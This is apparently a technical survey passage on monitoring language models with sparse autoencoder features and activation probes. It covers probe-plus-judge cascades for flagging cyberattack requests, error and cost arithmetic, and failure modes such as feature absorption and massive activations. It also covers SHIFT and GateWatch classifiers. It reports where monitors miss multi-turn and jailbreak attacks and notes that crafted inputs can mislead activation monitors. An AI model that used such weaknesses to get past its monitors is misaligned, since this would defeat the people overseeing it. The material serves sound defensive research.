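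| What they compared | Tokens, SAE method | Tokens, summarizing | Tokens, clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chat model with nine others, for three models | 3.5 million | 25.3 million | 27.5 million |
| A fine-tuned model with its base model | 0.7 million | 1.7 million | 1.3 million |
| Replies with and without an added prompt | 7.4 million | 15.4 million | 13.3 million |

Jiang and colleagues describe this as a saving of two to eight times. The saving is largest when there are many models to compare, because the SAE method can reuse each reply's features, while a language model must reread the replies for every comparison. However, the table lists tokens rather than dollars, and the methods used different models. In the last row, the SAE method used Llama 70B for 6.3 million of its tokens, while the other methods mostly used Gemini 2.5 Flash.

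SAE features weren't clearly more accurate than a simple prompt to GPT-5 at identifying known differences between collections. GPT-5 rated how close each method's answer came to the true one, from 0 to 1. For film genres, the SAE scored 0.75 and the prompt scored 0.90. For changes of tone, the SAE scored 0.80 and the prompt scored 0.78. The SAE also had five chances, because GPT-5 was told to rate the closest match among the SAE's top five features.

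Features did better at finding patterns that nobody had thought to look for. Jiang and colleagues hid ten texts with odd pairings, such as Croatian with many emojis, among 990 others. The SAE method found the pairings, while a language model found them only when the texts were in certain orders. Features also revealed that in the training data of Tulu 3, an open model, replies to certain math prompts tended to include the phrase "I hope it is correct". Tests showed that Tulu 3 had learned this pattern and sometimes used the phrase on coding questions too.

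### What features replace, and what still needs checking

*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduces HypotheSAEs, a method for finding concepts that predict an outcome, such as whether readers click on a headline. The method trains a small SAE on embeddings, which are single vectors that each summarize a whole text. A sparse regression then selects the features that predict the outcome, and a language model labels only those. The table gives the time and cost of finding what distinguishes Republican from Democratic speeches in the US Congress.

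| Method | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 18 minutes | $1.29 |
| HypotheSAEs without checking its labels | 8 minutes | $0.15 |
| BERTopic, which clusters texts by topic | 3 minutes | $0.19 |
| HypoGeniC, in which a language model proposes and tests concepts | 575 minutes | $11.02 |
| NLParam, in which a language model labels a trained network's neurons | 905 minutes | $69.92 |

HypoGeniC and NLParam were slow and expensive even though they used only 20,000 speeches, while HypotheSAEs used 114,000. Both use a language model to annotate the training texts for each concept they consider. On 200,000 restaurant reviews, that would cost over $500 and take 78 hours, compared with about $1 and 20 minutes for HypotheSAEs.

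Movva and colleagues also tested whether the methods could recover topics that people had assigned to Wikipedia articles and congressional bills. HypotheSAEs had F1 scores between 0.47 and 0.67, BERTopic between 0.40 and 0.65, and the other two methods between 0.12 and 0.32. These scores don't measure the features directly, because GPT-4o-mini annotated the test texts using each feature's label. HypotheSAEs used features instead of annotation to find concepts, but still relied on a language model's annotations to test them.

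Most of the $1.29 pays for checking that labels match features. For each feature, a language model writes three candidate labels. GPT-4o-mini then uses each label to annotate 100 texts with high activations and 100 with low activations, and the program keeps the label with the highest F1.

Movva and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a poor label can distort a finding. Suppose the outcome lies between 0 and 1. Let S be the difference in its average between texts where the feature fires and texts where it doesn't, and let S′ be the same difference for the concept that the label names. Then:

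|S′ − S| ≤ (1 − the lower of precision and recall) / (the lower of the share of texts without the concept and the share where the feature is silent)

For example, suppose a feature fires in 10% of restaurant reviews, 80% of the reviews it fires on mention food poisoning, and it fires on 90% of all reviews that mention it. Suppose also that reviews that activate the feature are 40 percentage points more likely to be negative than other reviews. The difference for reviews that mention food poisoning can be at most 0.2/0.9, or about 22 points, away from that figure, so those reviews are at least 18 points more likely to be negative than reviews that don't mention it.

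Two later methods build on this approach. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) selects features while accounting for other factors that researchers name in advance. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) adds formal statistical tests for large numbers of concepts.

A label can describe a feature well without matching the researcher's definition. In *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026), a language model and three psychologists each judged whether 723 candidate features were valid. The language model kept 286, including 103 (75%) of the 138 that the psychologists kept. The psychologists rejected the other 183, or 64% of those the model kept. The researchers now have a psychologist check the model's choices and refer doubtful ones to a panel of three.

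Two other papers give more support to using language models as checkers, but their tests are easier or narrower. In *C$^{2}$R* (2026), GPT-5-mini gave the same answer as people 97.3% of the time when both used a feature's label to predict which texts would activate it. This tests whether the label fits the feature but not whether the feature fits a definition. *Less is Enough* (2026) had two people review 100 features per task that GPT-4o-mini had marked as relevant. Such a review can find features the model wrongly included but not those it wrongly left out.

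For a concept with a clear definition, asking a language model about each text is often simpler, and it can be cheaper than most studies suggest. *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs* (2026) attributes the waste to classifying one text at a time. Peng, Movva and colleagues, the team behind HypotheSAEs, similarly argue in *Position* (2026) that SAEs may be less effective for acting on known concepts but are especially good at discovering unknown ones.

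### A cheap probe followed by a judge

For a known concept in live traffic, a service can use a probe for the easy cases and a judge for the rest. The rule needs two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂:

- If the probe's score is at or below τ₁, treat the text as harmless.
- If the score is between τ₁ and τ₂, ask the judge.
- If the score is at or above τ₂, treat the text as harmful.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested this design on requests for help with cyberattacks. Their probe uses raw activations and costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The last row combines all nine types of test prompt into one error rate, which counts false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as much as missed attacks.

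| Error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary short prompts | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on harmless security questions | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Missed attacks spread over several turns | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Missed attacks using known jailbreaks | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Weighted error | 2.64% | 2.04% |

The probe and the judge make different mistakes, so each can correct some of the other's. When the probe passed about 8% of cases to Flash, the weighted error was lower than for either one alone, though the margins of error were wide. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) describes a variant that sends the most uncertain cases to a language model and averages the two scores, which also outperformed either monitor alone.

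The next table applies published figures to one million short messages. A human label costs $0.083 and a judge's label costs $0.001, as they did for the TikTok comments. A probe on a model that is already running costs one ten-thousandth as much as the judge, the ratio reported for Gemini. A probe that needs a sidecar costs one tenth as much as the judge, which was the smallest saving in the Rakuten study. In the two-stage designs, the judge receives 8% of messages.

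| Design | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| People label everything | 1,000,000 × $0.083 | $83,000 |
| The judge reads everything | 1,000,000 × $0.001 | $1,000 |
| Sidecar probe, then judge | $100 + 80,000 × $0.001 | $180 |
| Sidecar probe alone | $1,000 / 10 | $100 |
| Probe on the running model, then judge | $0.10 + 80,000 × $0.001 | $80.10 |
| Probe on the running model alone | $1,000 / 10,000 | $0.10 |

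These figures come from different models and tasks, so they are only a rough guide. They also leave out the cost of training and testing. At the same prices, getting 3,800 training labels from a language model would add about $4, and having people label 1,000 test messages would add $83.

When the probe runs on an existing model, the judge accounts for nearly all the cost of the two-stage design. Making the probe cheaper therefore saves almost nothing, while halving the share of doubtful cases saves $40. A better but more expensive probe could therefore reduce the total cost. If an SAE raised the probe's cost to $10, it would roughly break even by reducing the doubtful share from 8% to 7%. The length of the doubtful texts also affects the cost. Kramár and colleagues report that one two-stage design cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash alone in a test where some prompts ran to about a million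 tokens.

The design can also reduce false alarms. Suppose 1,000 of the million messages are harmful, and the judge catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. If it checks every message, it finds 900 harmful messages and raises 9,990 false alarms.

Now suppose the probe sends 80,000 messages to the judge, 700 of them harmful. It flags another 350 without the judge, 250 of them correctly, and clears the rest, including 50 harmful ones. The judge catches 630 of the 700 harmful messages it receives and wrongly flags 793 harmless ones. Together they find 880 of the 1,000 harmful messages and raise 893 false alarms, less than a tenth as many as before.

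This assumes that the judge is as accurate on doubtful messages as on ordinary ones, which is optimistic because doubtful messages tend to be harder. The judge never receives the 50 harmful messages that the probe cleared, so even a perfect judge could not catch them. A service like Rakuten's, where a miss is the worst error, would have to set τ₁ low and send more messages to the judge.

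## Why do triggers and classifiers miss cases or raise false alarms?

Most concepts worth monitoring are rare, so even a detector with low error rates can be wrong most of the times it fires. Suppose 1 prompt in 1,000 asks for help with a weapon, and a detector has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%. Out of 100,000 prompts, 100 ask for this help, and the detector catches 95 of them. It also fires on 1% of the other 99,900, which is 999 prompts. Only 95 of its 1,094 alarms, about 9%, are correct.

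If a share π of prompts contains the concept, the general formula is:

precision = (recall × π) / (recall × π + false-positive rate × (1 − π))

The next table keeps the recall at 95% and changes only the false-positive rate.

| False-positive rate | Correct alarms per 100,000 prompts | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
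| 0.01% | 95 | 10 | 90% |

If a judge or a human reviewer checks the alarms, false ones mainly waste time and money. With conditional steering, nobody checks them, so the false-positive rate is the share of ordinary prompts whose replies the program alters. A service that receives a million ordinary prompts a day would alter 10,000 replies by mistake at a rate of 1%, and 100 at 0.01%. A developer would need to test the detector on about 30,000 ordinary prompts without a single false alarm to be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 0.01%.

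Requiring the trigger to fire on at least two tokens reduces false alarms but misses more real cases. Suppose a trigger fires by mistake on 1 token in 10,000, and ordinary prompts have 100 tokens. If the mistakes are independent, about 1% of ordinary prompts contain at least one, but only 0.005% contain two or more. If a prompt about weapons has five relevant tokens and the trigger has an independent 45% chance of firing on each, it fires at least once in 95% of such prompts and at least twice in 74%. If 100 out of 100,000 prompts are about weapons, the two-token rule would flag 74 prompts correctly and 5 wrongly. In practice, the rule prevents fewer false alarms than this because mistakes tend to repeat within a prompt. For example, a weapons feature that fires on "shoot" in a question about photography will probably fire again if the word reappears.

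### Splitting: one concept, several features

Recall falls when a concept doesn't match any single feature. In feature splitting, the SAE divides a concept among several features, each covering part of it. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) studied this with a concept that is easy to check, the first letter of a word. One Gemma Scope SAE had separate features for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and a capital "L". A trigger that used only one of these features would miss the tokens that the other detects. The paper counted a concept as split if adding a feature to a classifier raised its F1 by more than 0.03, and clear splits raised it by 0.05 to 0.1.

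*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) measured splitting in SAEs with about 65,000 features, of which an average of 40 were active per token. The BatchTopK SAEs split each letter across three features on average.

Split features are fairly easy to find, so a developer can set a trigger to fire when any of them is active, or give them all to a classifier. Such a trigger also combines the features' false alarms. If three features each misfire on 0.1% of ordinary prompts, the trigger misfires on up to 0.3%. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), a study of bird photographs, found that a well-chosen group of features matched attributes such as plumage color better than the best single feature, for all four SAE types it tested. Adding features without regard to their relevance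 made the match steadily worse.

### Absorption: a general feature with gaps

Feature absorption is harder to notice because the main feature works in most cases. Chanin and colleagues studied a feature that detects tokens starting with "s", with an F1 of 0.81. It fires on most of these tokens but not on "short", where a feature for that specific word fires instead.

The direction of the "short" feature contains a small "starts with S" component, about a fifth as large as the one in the main "starts with S" feature. But the "short" feature's activation on that word is about five times as large, so it contributes roughly the same amount. Removing the "short" feature weakened the model's preference for the right letter far more than removing any other feature did. After the researchers took the "starts with S" component out of the feature's direction, removing the feature no longer had a significant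 effect. The model's activation therefore still contained the information that "short" starts with "s", even though the main feature for it did not activate.

This arrangement lowers the training loss. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and w the direction for the word "short". Because "short" always starts with "s", its activation contains s + w. Two separate features can reconstruct that sum if both are active. If the "short" feature instead has s + w as its decoder direction, it can reconstruct the sum equally well alone, which reduces the penalty by λ each time the word occurs.

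Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data. A general feature was present in 25% of the examples and a specific one in 5%, always together with the general one. The SAE learned a version of the general feature that did not fire when the specific one was present. A trigger built on it would miss a fifth of the examples that contain the general feature.

The same could happen with any category and its members. A feature for explosives might not activate on "dynamite" if dynamite has its own feature. A developer would not find this gap by looking at the texts that activate the explosives feature, because the missed cases aren't among them. The developer has to start from texts that contain the concept and examine the ones where the feature doesn't activate.

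Absorption occurred in every SAE that Chanin and colleagues tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. SAEs with few active features per token also tended to have first-letter features with high precision and low recall, while SAEs with many had the reverse. In Gemma 2 2B, F1 was highest with about 25 to 50 active features in the earlier layers and 50 to 100 in the later ones. No SAE matched a probe on raw activations.

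The best-tested remedy is the Matryoshka SAE, which Bussmann and colleagues trained at five nested sizes at once. The first 2,048 features have to reconstruct the activation as well as they can on their own, then the first 6,144, and so on up to 65,536. If "starts with S" is among the first 2,048 features and "short" is not, the "short" feature can't fill a gap in the first reconstruction, so training no longer favors leaving that gap. The table compares the two designs with an average of 40 active features.

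| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

The absorption rate is the share of tokens that a raw-activation probe classifies correctly but whose letter another feature has absorbed. Nested training took about 50% longer than ordinary training. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) also found the least absorption in Matryoshka SAEs when they compared designs using *SAEBench*, a set of tests for SAEs. The other designs they tested got worse as the number of features grew. However, *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that nested training doesn't fully remove these defects. Kantamneni and colleagues found no statistically significant gain in classification from newer SAE designs.

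A low absorption rate also doesn't guarantee high recall, because the rate leaves out cases where no other feature takes over. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026), the main feature for "s" in a small TopK SAE had a recall of 0.77 and a precision of 0.76. Across SAEs, the share of missed tokens correlated only weakly with the absorption rate (r = 0.15). The paper also argues that the absorbing feature isn't always a special case of the general one. One feature represented "s near the start" and another "st anywhere", and they competed only on tokens such as "stasis". A developer who searches only for narrower versions of a concept could therefore miss some features that absorb it.

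A developer who already has an SAE can find the features that fire on missed examples and add them to the classifier. But absorption can involve many features, each covering a few words, so a probe trained on raw activations may take less work.

### Concepts without a feature

An SAE may have no feature for a concept, as with the London boroughs missing from Claude 3 Sonnet's features. The concept then remains in the error term, or other features represent it only in part. Rare concepts are especially likely to lack a feature. The bird study found no dedicated feature for purple underparts, which appear in very few of its photographs, and none of the four images it retrieved for purple underparts showed them.

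Engels and Smith (*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, 2024) found that a linear function of the original activation could predict about half of the SAE's error vector. The other half seemed to contain fewer features that the SAE had not learned. A linear probe may therefore still be able to detect much of what an SAE misses. This fits Bricken and colleagues' finding that a classifier using only the error could detect bioweapons prompts.

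Good reconstruction doesn't show that an SAE has found the right features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026) tested SAEs on artificial activations built from known features. Three of four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of those features while explaining about 71% of the variance. But such results depend heavily on the setup. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe another artificial test in which a TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of the features when 20 were active at a time and 23.4% when 50 were.

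Whether an SAE has a feature for a given concept also depends partly on chance. According to *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, two SAEs for Llama 3 8B that differed only in their random starting weights shared just 30% of their features. A concept missing from one SAE may therefore have a feature in another, and retraining an SAE may remove the feature that a trigger depends on.

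Lamsiyah and colleagues report that an SAE is more likely to learn rare concepts when its training data includes more examples of them. For a single known concept, it takes fewer resources to train a probe on the raw activations, or to add a classifier on the SAE's error, which helped in the bioweapons experiment.

### Labels that fit only the strongest activations

False alarms often occur because a feature's label describes only its strongest activations. Suppose a feature labeled "Golden Gate Bridge" fires in 1,000 texts. In 50 of them its activation is above 5, and 48 of those mention the bridge. In the other 950 it fires more weakly, and only 95 of those mention the bridge. The rest are about other bridges and tourist sights. A trigger that accepts any activation has a precision of 143/1,000, or 14%. Raising the threshold to 5 increases the precision to 96%, but the trigger then catches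 only 48 of the 143 texts that mention the bridge.

Weak activations may have no clear meaning, which Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues list among the main flaws of SAEs. Relying on a feature's label can also hurt detection. In AxBench, features chosen by label did much worse at detection than features chosen with labeled examples.

EleutherAI found that labels written from the whole range of activations are more accurate. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend testing a label on texts that resemble the concept but lack it, and on counterexamples that separate the feature from similar ones. Better labels help a developer reject a bad trigger, but they don't make the feature more precise.

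Some features fire too often to be useful triggers for a rare concept, whatever their label. Smith and colleagues found that TopK and JumpReLU SAEs both learn features that fire on more than about 10% of tokens and are often uninterpretable. An average interpretability score can hide these features because it weights all features equally, so the researchers weight each feature's score by how often it fires. They also modified the JumpReLU penalty by adding a term that grows with the square of a feature's firing frequency. This removed most of the very frequent features and made reconstruction slightly worse, while frequency-weighted interpretability stayed the same or improved.

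### Features that follow words instead of meaning

Many features respond to a particular word or punctuation mark. A typical Gemma Scope label is "the phrase 'The' at the start of sentences". In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2026) attribute this partly to the training method, which treats each token as unrelated to its neighbors. They joined a Latin passage by Newton, a genetics question and an English translation of the Bhagavad Gita into one text. The most active features of a Matryoshka SAE fired in all three passages, and their activations rose and fell almost from token to token.

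A feature for a word raises false alarms when the word has another meaning, and it misses paraphrases, as the "living room" feature missed the French phrase. When a feature's activation keeps crossing its threshold, steering switches on and off within a sentence.

Bhalla and colleagues train a Temporal SAE by reserving 20% of its features for meaning and context. An added loss term pushes these features to be more alike at neighboring tokens of one text than across different texts. The remaining features are free to change at every token. The researchers measured steadiness by dividing each feature's largest jump between neighboring tokens by the change in the model's activation. In Gemma 2 2B, this ratio was 0.10 for the reserved features and 0.15 for the corresponding group in a Matryoshka SAE. Over all features, the ratios were nearly equal, at 0.13 and 0.14, so a developer would have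 to pick triggers from the reserved group to get steadier ones.

Probes on Temporal SAE features were also clearly better at recognizing the subject of an exam question, with little or no loss on parts of speech. In a small Pythia model, replacing the Temporal SAE's added loss term with a simple penalty on changes between neighboring tokens lowered subject accuracy by 7 percentage points.

Steadier features can cause a different kind of false alarm by continuing to fire after the text has moved on to an unrelated subject. Bhalla and colleagues noticed some features doing this in another joined text. Pooling an ordinary SAE's feature activations over several tokens also reduces the noise, but it delays a trigger that has to act during the reply.

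### Training data that differs from the monitored text

An SAE learns features from its training text, which may differ from the text a monitor reads. Google DeepMind trained its first SAEs for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B on the chat model's activations, but the text was ordinary pretraining data formatted as user messages. Further training on real chat conversations closed about half of the gap between SAE probes and raw-activation probes.

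Smith and colleagues tried to improve the probes further by training SAEs from scratch on chat data, resetting some of the features before further training, or adding the probe's own prompts to the SAE's training data. None of these made a significant difference. They recommend taking an SAE trained on general text and training it further on a little chat data, because this takes the least compute.

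An SAE's training data can matter more than whether it was trained on the base or chat version of the model. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* examines Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a small model in which a single known direction controls refusal. SAEs trained on web text couldn't represent this direction with a few understandable features. An SAE trained on a large collection of chat conversations represented it more accurately and with fewer features. For this task, SAEs trained on the base model with chat data also did better than SAEs trained on the chat model with web text. A base-model SAE can therefore be a reasonable choice for a chat model, but the developer should set the trigger's threshold on activations from the chat model, because a feature may fire more or less strongly there than in the base model.

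Triggers and classifiers can also fail when the subject changes. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) tested Gemma 2 features for detecting whether a question is answerable on a varied set of question datasets, and found that probes on the residual stream outperformed them. People can also construct inputs that mislead activation monitors, so error rates measured on ordinary text may not hold against someone trying to avoid detection.

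### Massive activations

A few numbers in a model's activations can be far larger than the rest, mostly at certain tokens such as the first one. These massive activations help the model create attention sinks, which are tokens that draw a lot of attention regardless of their meaning. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows how these activations distort SAEs. In the middle layers of the ten models studied, 70% to 99.9% of the variance in activations lay along one direction, the first principal component.

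An SAE can reconstruct one dominant direction in many ways. Suppose the model's activation is (10, 0). One feature with direction (1, 0) and activation 10 reconstructs it exactly. So do two features with directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) and activations of 6.25 each, because their second components cancel. TopK limits the number of active features but not the size of their activations, so it does not favor the first solution as long as enough features are available. Each training run therefore learns a different set of such features.

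Removing one feature of the pair leaves (5, 3.75) or (5, −3.75), which damages the activation in an unrelated direction. Ranking features by how much damage their removal causes therefore puts these arbitrary features at the top. In strongly affected models, about 47 of the 50 top-ranked features had no match in a second training run, compared with about 27 of 50 randomly chosen features.

The dominant direction also inflates the usual measure of reconstruction quality. The SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained.

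One remedy is to subtract the dominant component from each activation, train the SAE on what remains, and add the component back after decoding. In affected models, this raised the share of the top 50 features that recurred in another run from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Reconstruction error outside the dominant direction fell by 33.9% for Qwen and by 0.8–4.9% for the other models. For an existing SAE, dropping from the ranking the few features that partly align with the dominant direction has a similar effect on which features recur and requires no retraining.

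The remedy hardly changed classification accuracy when Delisle and Tan trained probes on 20 features for four tasks, including film review sentiment and news topics. Average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point for every model, and results for single tasks ranged from 2.44 points worse to 3.13 points better. Massive activations therefore don't seem to explain why SAE probes so often do worse than probes on raw activations. The remedy probably made little difference because these probes use the features that best separate the labels, and the arbitrary features are unlikely to be among them.

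The effect is larger when a developer chooses features by their influence on the output. In a test of switching a model between "is" and "are" by editing five top-ranked features, the retrained SAE raised the success rate in Pythia 1.4B from 0% to 37.5%. The success rate reached only 2% in Qwen 2.5 7B and stayed at 64–65% in Gemma 2 2B, where one direction dominates less. Labels for the top-ranked features in Pythia 1.4B also became better at predicting when the features fire, with AUROC rising from 0.551 to 0.732 in one comparison, but these scores fell for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B.

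Delisle and Tan found little distortion in the reconstruction scores of Gemma Scope's public SAEs. With *Qwen-Scope*, also public, they found severe distortion until they excluded the roughly 0.8% of activation vectors with extreme lengths. Qwen's team had left such vectors out of the training data, so a monitor built on the Qwen-Scope SAEs should skip them too.

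## Can people understand these monitors, and can a live service afford them?

Someone who can read a classifier's inputs may notice a mistake that no test has revealed. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) tested whether a person could then correct such a mistake without new labels. They used the occupation classifier mentioned earlier, which had come to rely on gender. They trained it on short biographies of male professors and female nurses from the public Bias in Bios collection, then tested it on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

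Their method, SHIFT, has five steps:

1. Train a linear classifier on a language model's activations.
2. Estimate how much each SAE feature contributes to its accuracy.
3. Look at the most important features and mark those that have nothing to do with profession.
4. Set the marked features to zero whenever the model runs.
5. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same biased biographies.

Removing features one at a time in step 2 would take a separate run of the model for each. Marks and colleagues instead estimate all the effects together from gradients:

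estimated rise in loss from removing a feature = −f × (slope of the loss with respect to f)

Here f is the feature's activation. If f is 4 and the loss falls by 0.1 for each unit of activation, the slope is −0.1, and removing the feature should raise the loss by about 0.4. The slope can change between zero and f, so the method averages it over ten points in that range.

This produced a list of 67 features for Pythia-70M and 46 for Gemma 2 2B. The researchers judged 55 of the Pythia features and 43 of the Gemma features irrelevant. The table gives accuracy on the balanced test set. "Worst group" is the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of gender and profession.

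| Classifier | Pythia | Pythia, worst group | Gemma | Gemma, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on biased biographies | 61.9% | 24.4% | 67.7% | 18.2% |
| After SHIFT | 88.5% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 50.0% |
| After SHIFT and retraining | 93.1% | 89.0% | 95.0% | 92.9% |
| Trained on balanced biographies | 93.0% | 91.9% | 95.0% | 93.1% |

With retraining, SHIFT did about as well as a classifier trained on balanced data. Removing the same number of randomly chosen features changed almost nothing, so the choice of features mattered.

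However, this bias was easy to remove. In *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, researchers deleted pronouns and gendered titles from the biased biographies. A probe on layer 1 of Pythia then scored 93.7% overall and 89.2% for the worst group. On layer 4, which Marks and colleagues had used, the same deletion gave only 86.5%. A developer with only biased data might not know which layer to choose.

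The post also shows that much of SHIFT's effect came from features for single words. Ten of the 55 features belonged to an SAE on the model's input embeddings, which represent each token before the model has taken in any context. Removing only those ten raised accuracy to 85.6%. The researchers consider the dataset too simple to test the method.

Deleting words requires knowing that gender is the problem, but someone inspecting features might discover that it is. Marks accepts that the result makes SHIFT less likely to work on harder tasks, but thinks the case for it still holds in principle. For example, no list of words separates a model that gives the answer it represents as correct from one that gives the answer its user favors. Another commenter doubts that such cases would arise often, because the effort spent interpreting features could instead go into collecting examples that distinguish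 the two models.

### Rules made of logic gates

A person using SHIFT had to read dozens of features. Spanioli and David designed GateWatch to produce classifiers that use only a few features, joined by at most five logic gates. Each gate combines two yes-or-no values. AND gives yes if both are yes, OR if at least one is, and XOR if exactly one is. NOT reverses a single value.

These rules use public SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, with 16,384 features at each of the model's 42 layers. A feature fires at a token if its activation exceeds the SAE's own threshold. For each text, GateWatch records three yes-or-no values per feature: whether it fires at the last token (LAST), anywhere in the text (ANY) and at least twice (COUNT2).

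A feature that fires at the third and fifth of six tokens has LAST = no, ANY = yes and COUNT2 = yes. Across all layers, each text has about two million such values. GateWatch ranks them by firing asymmetry, the difference in firing rates between the two classes, and keeps the highest.

If the classes are equally common, a rule that uses one value with asymmetry r has an accuracy of (1 + r)/2, so an asymmetry of 0.5 gives 75%. But the training sets had at most 924 texts, and among two million values, one unrelated to the label could reach an asymmetry of about 0.17 by chance and appear 58% accurate.

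GateWatch has three ways to turn the selected values into a rule. Search tries many logical formulas. Train learns the gates by gradient descent. Compile fits a logistic regression, rounds its weights, and uses chip-design software to convert the regression into gates. On the features of a single layer, the converted regressions had 6,157 gates on average, so Compile then removes the gates that matter least for validation accuracy. Search gave the most accurate five-gate rules on average.

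### One rule, from activation to answer

One of the rules sorts support tickets into those for human resources (HR) and those for IT. It has a single gate:

HR ticket = (feature A fires at the last token) OR (feature B fires at the last token)

Feature A is in layer 9, and its label refers to employment discrimination and related legal terms. Feature B is in layer 41.

Suppose a ticket ends with "I want to report unfair treatment". When the model finishes layer 9, the program computes A's score at the last token. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the score is 2.1 and the threshold is 1.5, so A is on. At layer 41, B's score is 0.4 and its threshold is 1.2, so B is off. The ticket goes to HR because at least one of the two is on.

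GateWatch stores the gate as a lookup table. It computes the row number as j = A + 2B, where A and B are each 1 for on and 0 for off.

| A | B | Row j | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | IT |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | HR |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | HR |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | HR |

The example ticket has j = 1. A rule with five gates has at most six inputs, so its truth table has at most 64 rows and fits in one 64-bit number. Looking up the answer takes the same time however the gates are arranged.

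This rule classified 72.7% of 403 test tickets correctly, compared with 62.0% for an SAE probe that could use all 16,384 features of one layer. Reading the rule also suggests where it will fail. A question about holiday pay has nothing to do with discrimination, so the rule can route it correctly only if B fires. If a complaint ends with "Thanks, Anna", A can fire only if attention has carried enough information about the complaint to the last token.

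### Accuracy depends on how much of the model a rule can read

Spanioli and David tested GateWatch on 24 of the 113 tasks from the study by Kantamneni and colleagues. The table gives average accuracy. Search built the five-gate rules.

| Classifier | What it reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best activation probe for each task | Layer 20, last token | 83.84% |
| SAE probe with 16,384 features | Layer 20, last token | 81.66% |
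| GateWatch | All layers, all tokens | 80.49% |
| GateWatch | All layers, last token | 78.54% |
| GateWatch | Layer 20, last token | 74.02% |

The rules in the third row used only 3.8 features and 3.5 gates on average, and their 1.17-point gap to the SAE probe is small enough to be chance. But the rules could use every token at every layer, while the SAE probe used one token at one layer. Under the same limit, GateWatch trailed the probe by 7.64 points. An SAE probe that could also choose from every layer and token might regain much of that lead, but the paper reports no such test.

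GateWatch matched or beat the SAE probe on 10 of the 24 tasks. On one of them, recognizing AI-generated text, its score of 98.84% means little, because 98.8% of the test texts belonged to one class.

The rules work best when the answer depends on what a text is about. On 13 such tasks, including spam and sentiment, they beat the SAE probe by an average of 2.57 points. On 11 tasks that require relating sentences or ideas, such as recognizing a paraphrase, they trailed it by 5.58 points. A few yes-or-no values can show that a text mentions two subjects, but they can't easily show how one statement relates to another.

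Using few values also limits accuracy. Suppose 40 tweets have the same eight values, and 30 of them are sad. Any rule based on those values must give all 40 the same answer, so it gets at most 30 right. In an analysis of tweets labeled for sadness, 95% shared their eight values with a tweet of the opposite label. With 128 values, only 0.2% did, but a person would have 128 values to read, and only about 7% of the test patterns had appeared before.

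Logic gates can express some rules that a weighted sum can't. In the earlier financial news example, news is bad if exactly one of two features fires, a rule that a single XOR gate can express. However, GateWatch would probably discard both features. If the four phrases in that example are equally common, each feature fires in half of the good news and half of the bad, so its asymmetry is zero.

The experimental results are consistent with this concern. A logistic regression given the same features as the Search rules scored about as well as the rules, although it can't represent XOR. Limiting the rules to simple gates therefore didn't reduce accuracy, but the gates' extra flexibility didn't measurably improve it.

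### An exact rule can still be hard to understand

The labels in GateWatch's spam rule include promotional offers for insurance and information about online lending, which are plausible signs of spam. Another GateWatch rule classifies whether a passage answers a question, using five features with labels about technological processes, intellectual property, social activism, emergencies and punctuation. A reader can follow every gate in that rule and still not know why it works. The labels may be wrong, or the rule may rely on accidental patterns in the dataset.

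Spanioli and David acknowledge that they haven't tested whether people understand or use these rules more reliably than a list of a linear probe's largest weights. A useful experiment would be to give people both kinds of monitor, ask them to predict which new texts each will misclassify, and compare their predictions with the results.

Another drawback is that GateWatch's rules return only yes or no. A probe produces a score, so a service can raise its threshold until false alarms are rare, or send middling scores to an LLM judge. With GateWatch, a developer who wants fewer false alarms has to change the rule or its features' thresholds. The paper reports accuracy on benchmark tasks, which doesn't show how many false alarms the rules would cause when a concept is rare.

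### Serving a thousand monitors

GateWatch is cheap to run because it computes only the features in its rules. Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 numbers in each activation, so a feature takes 3,584 multiplications per token. Four features take about 14,000, compared with 59 million for a full encoder with 16,384 features. The memory a rule needs is:

bytes = K × (2 × d + 8) + 4 × G

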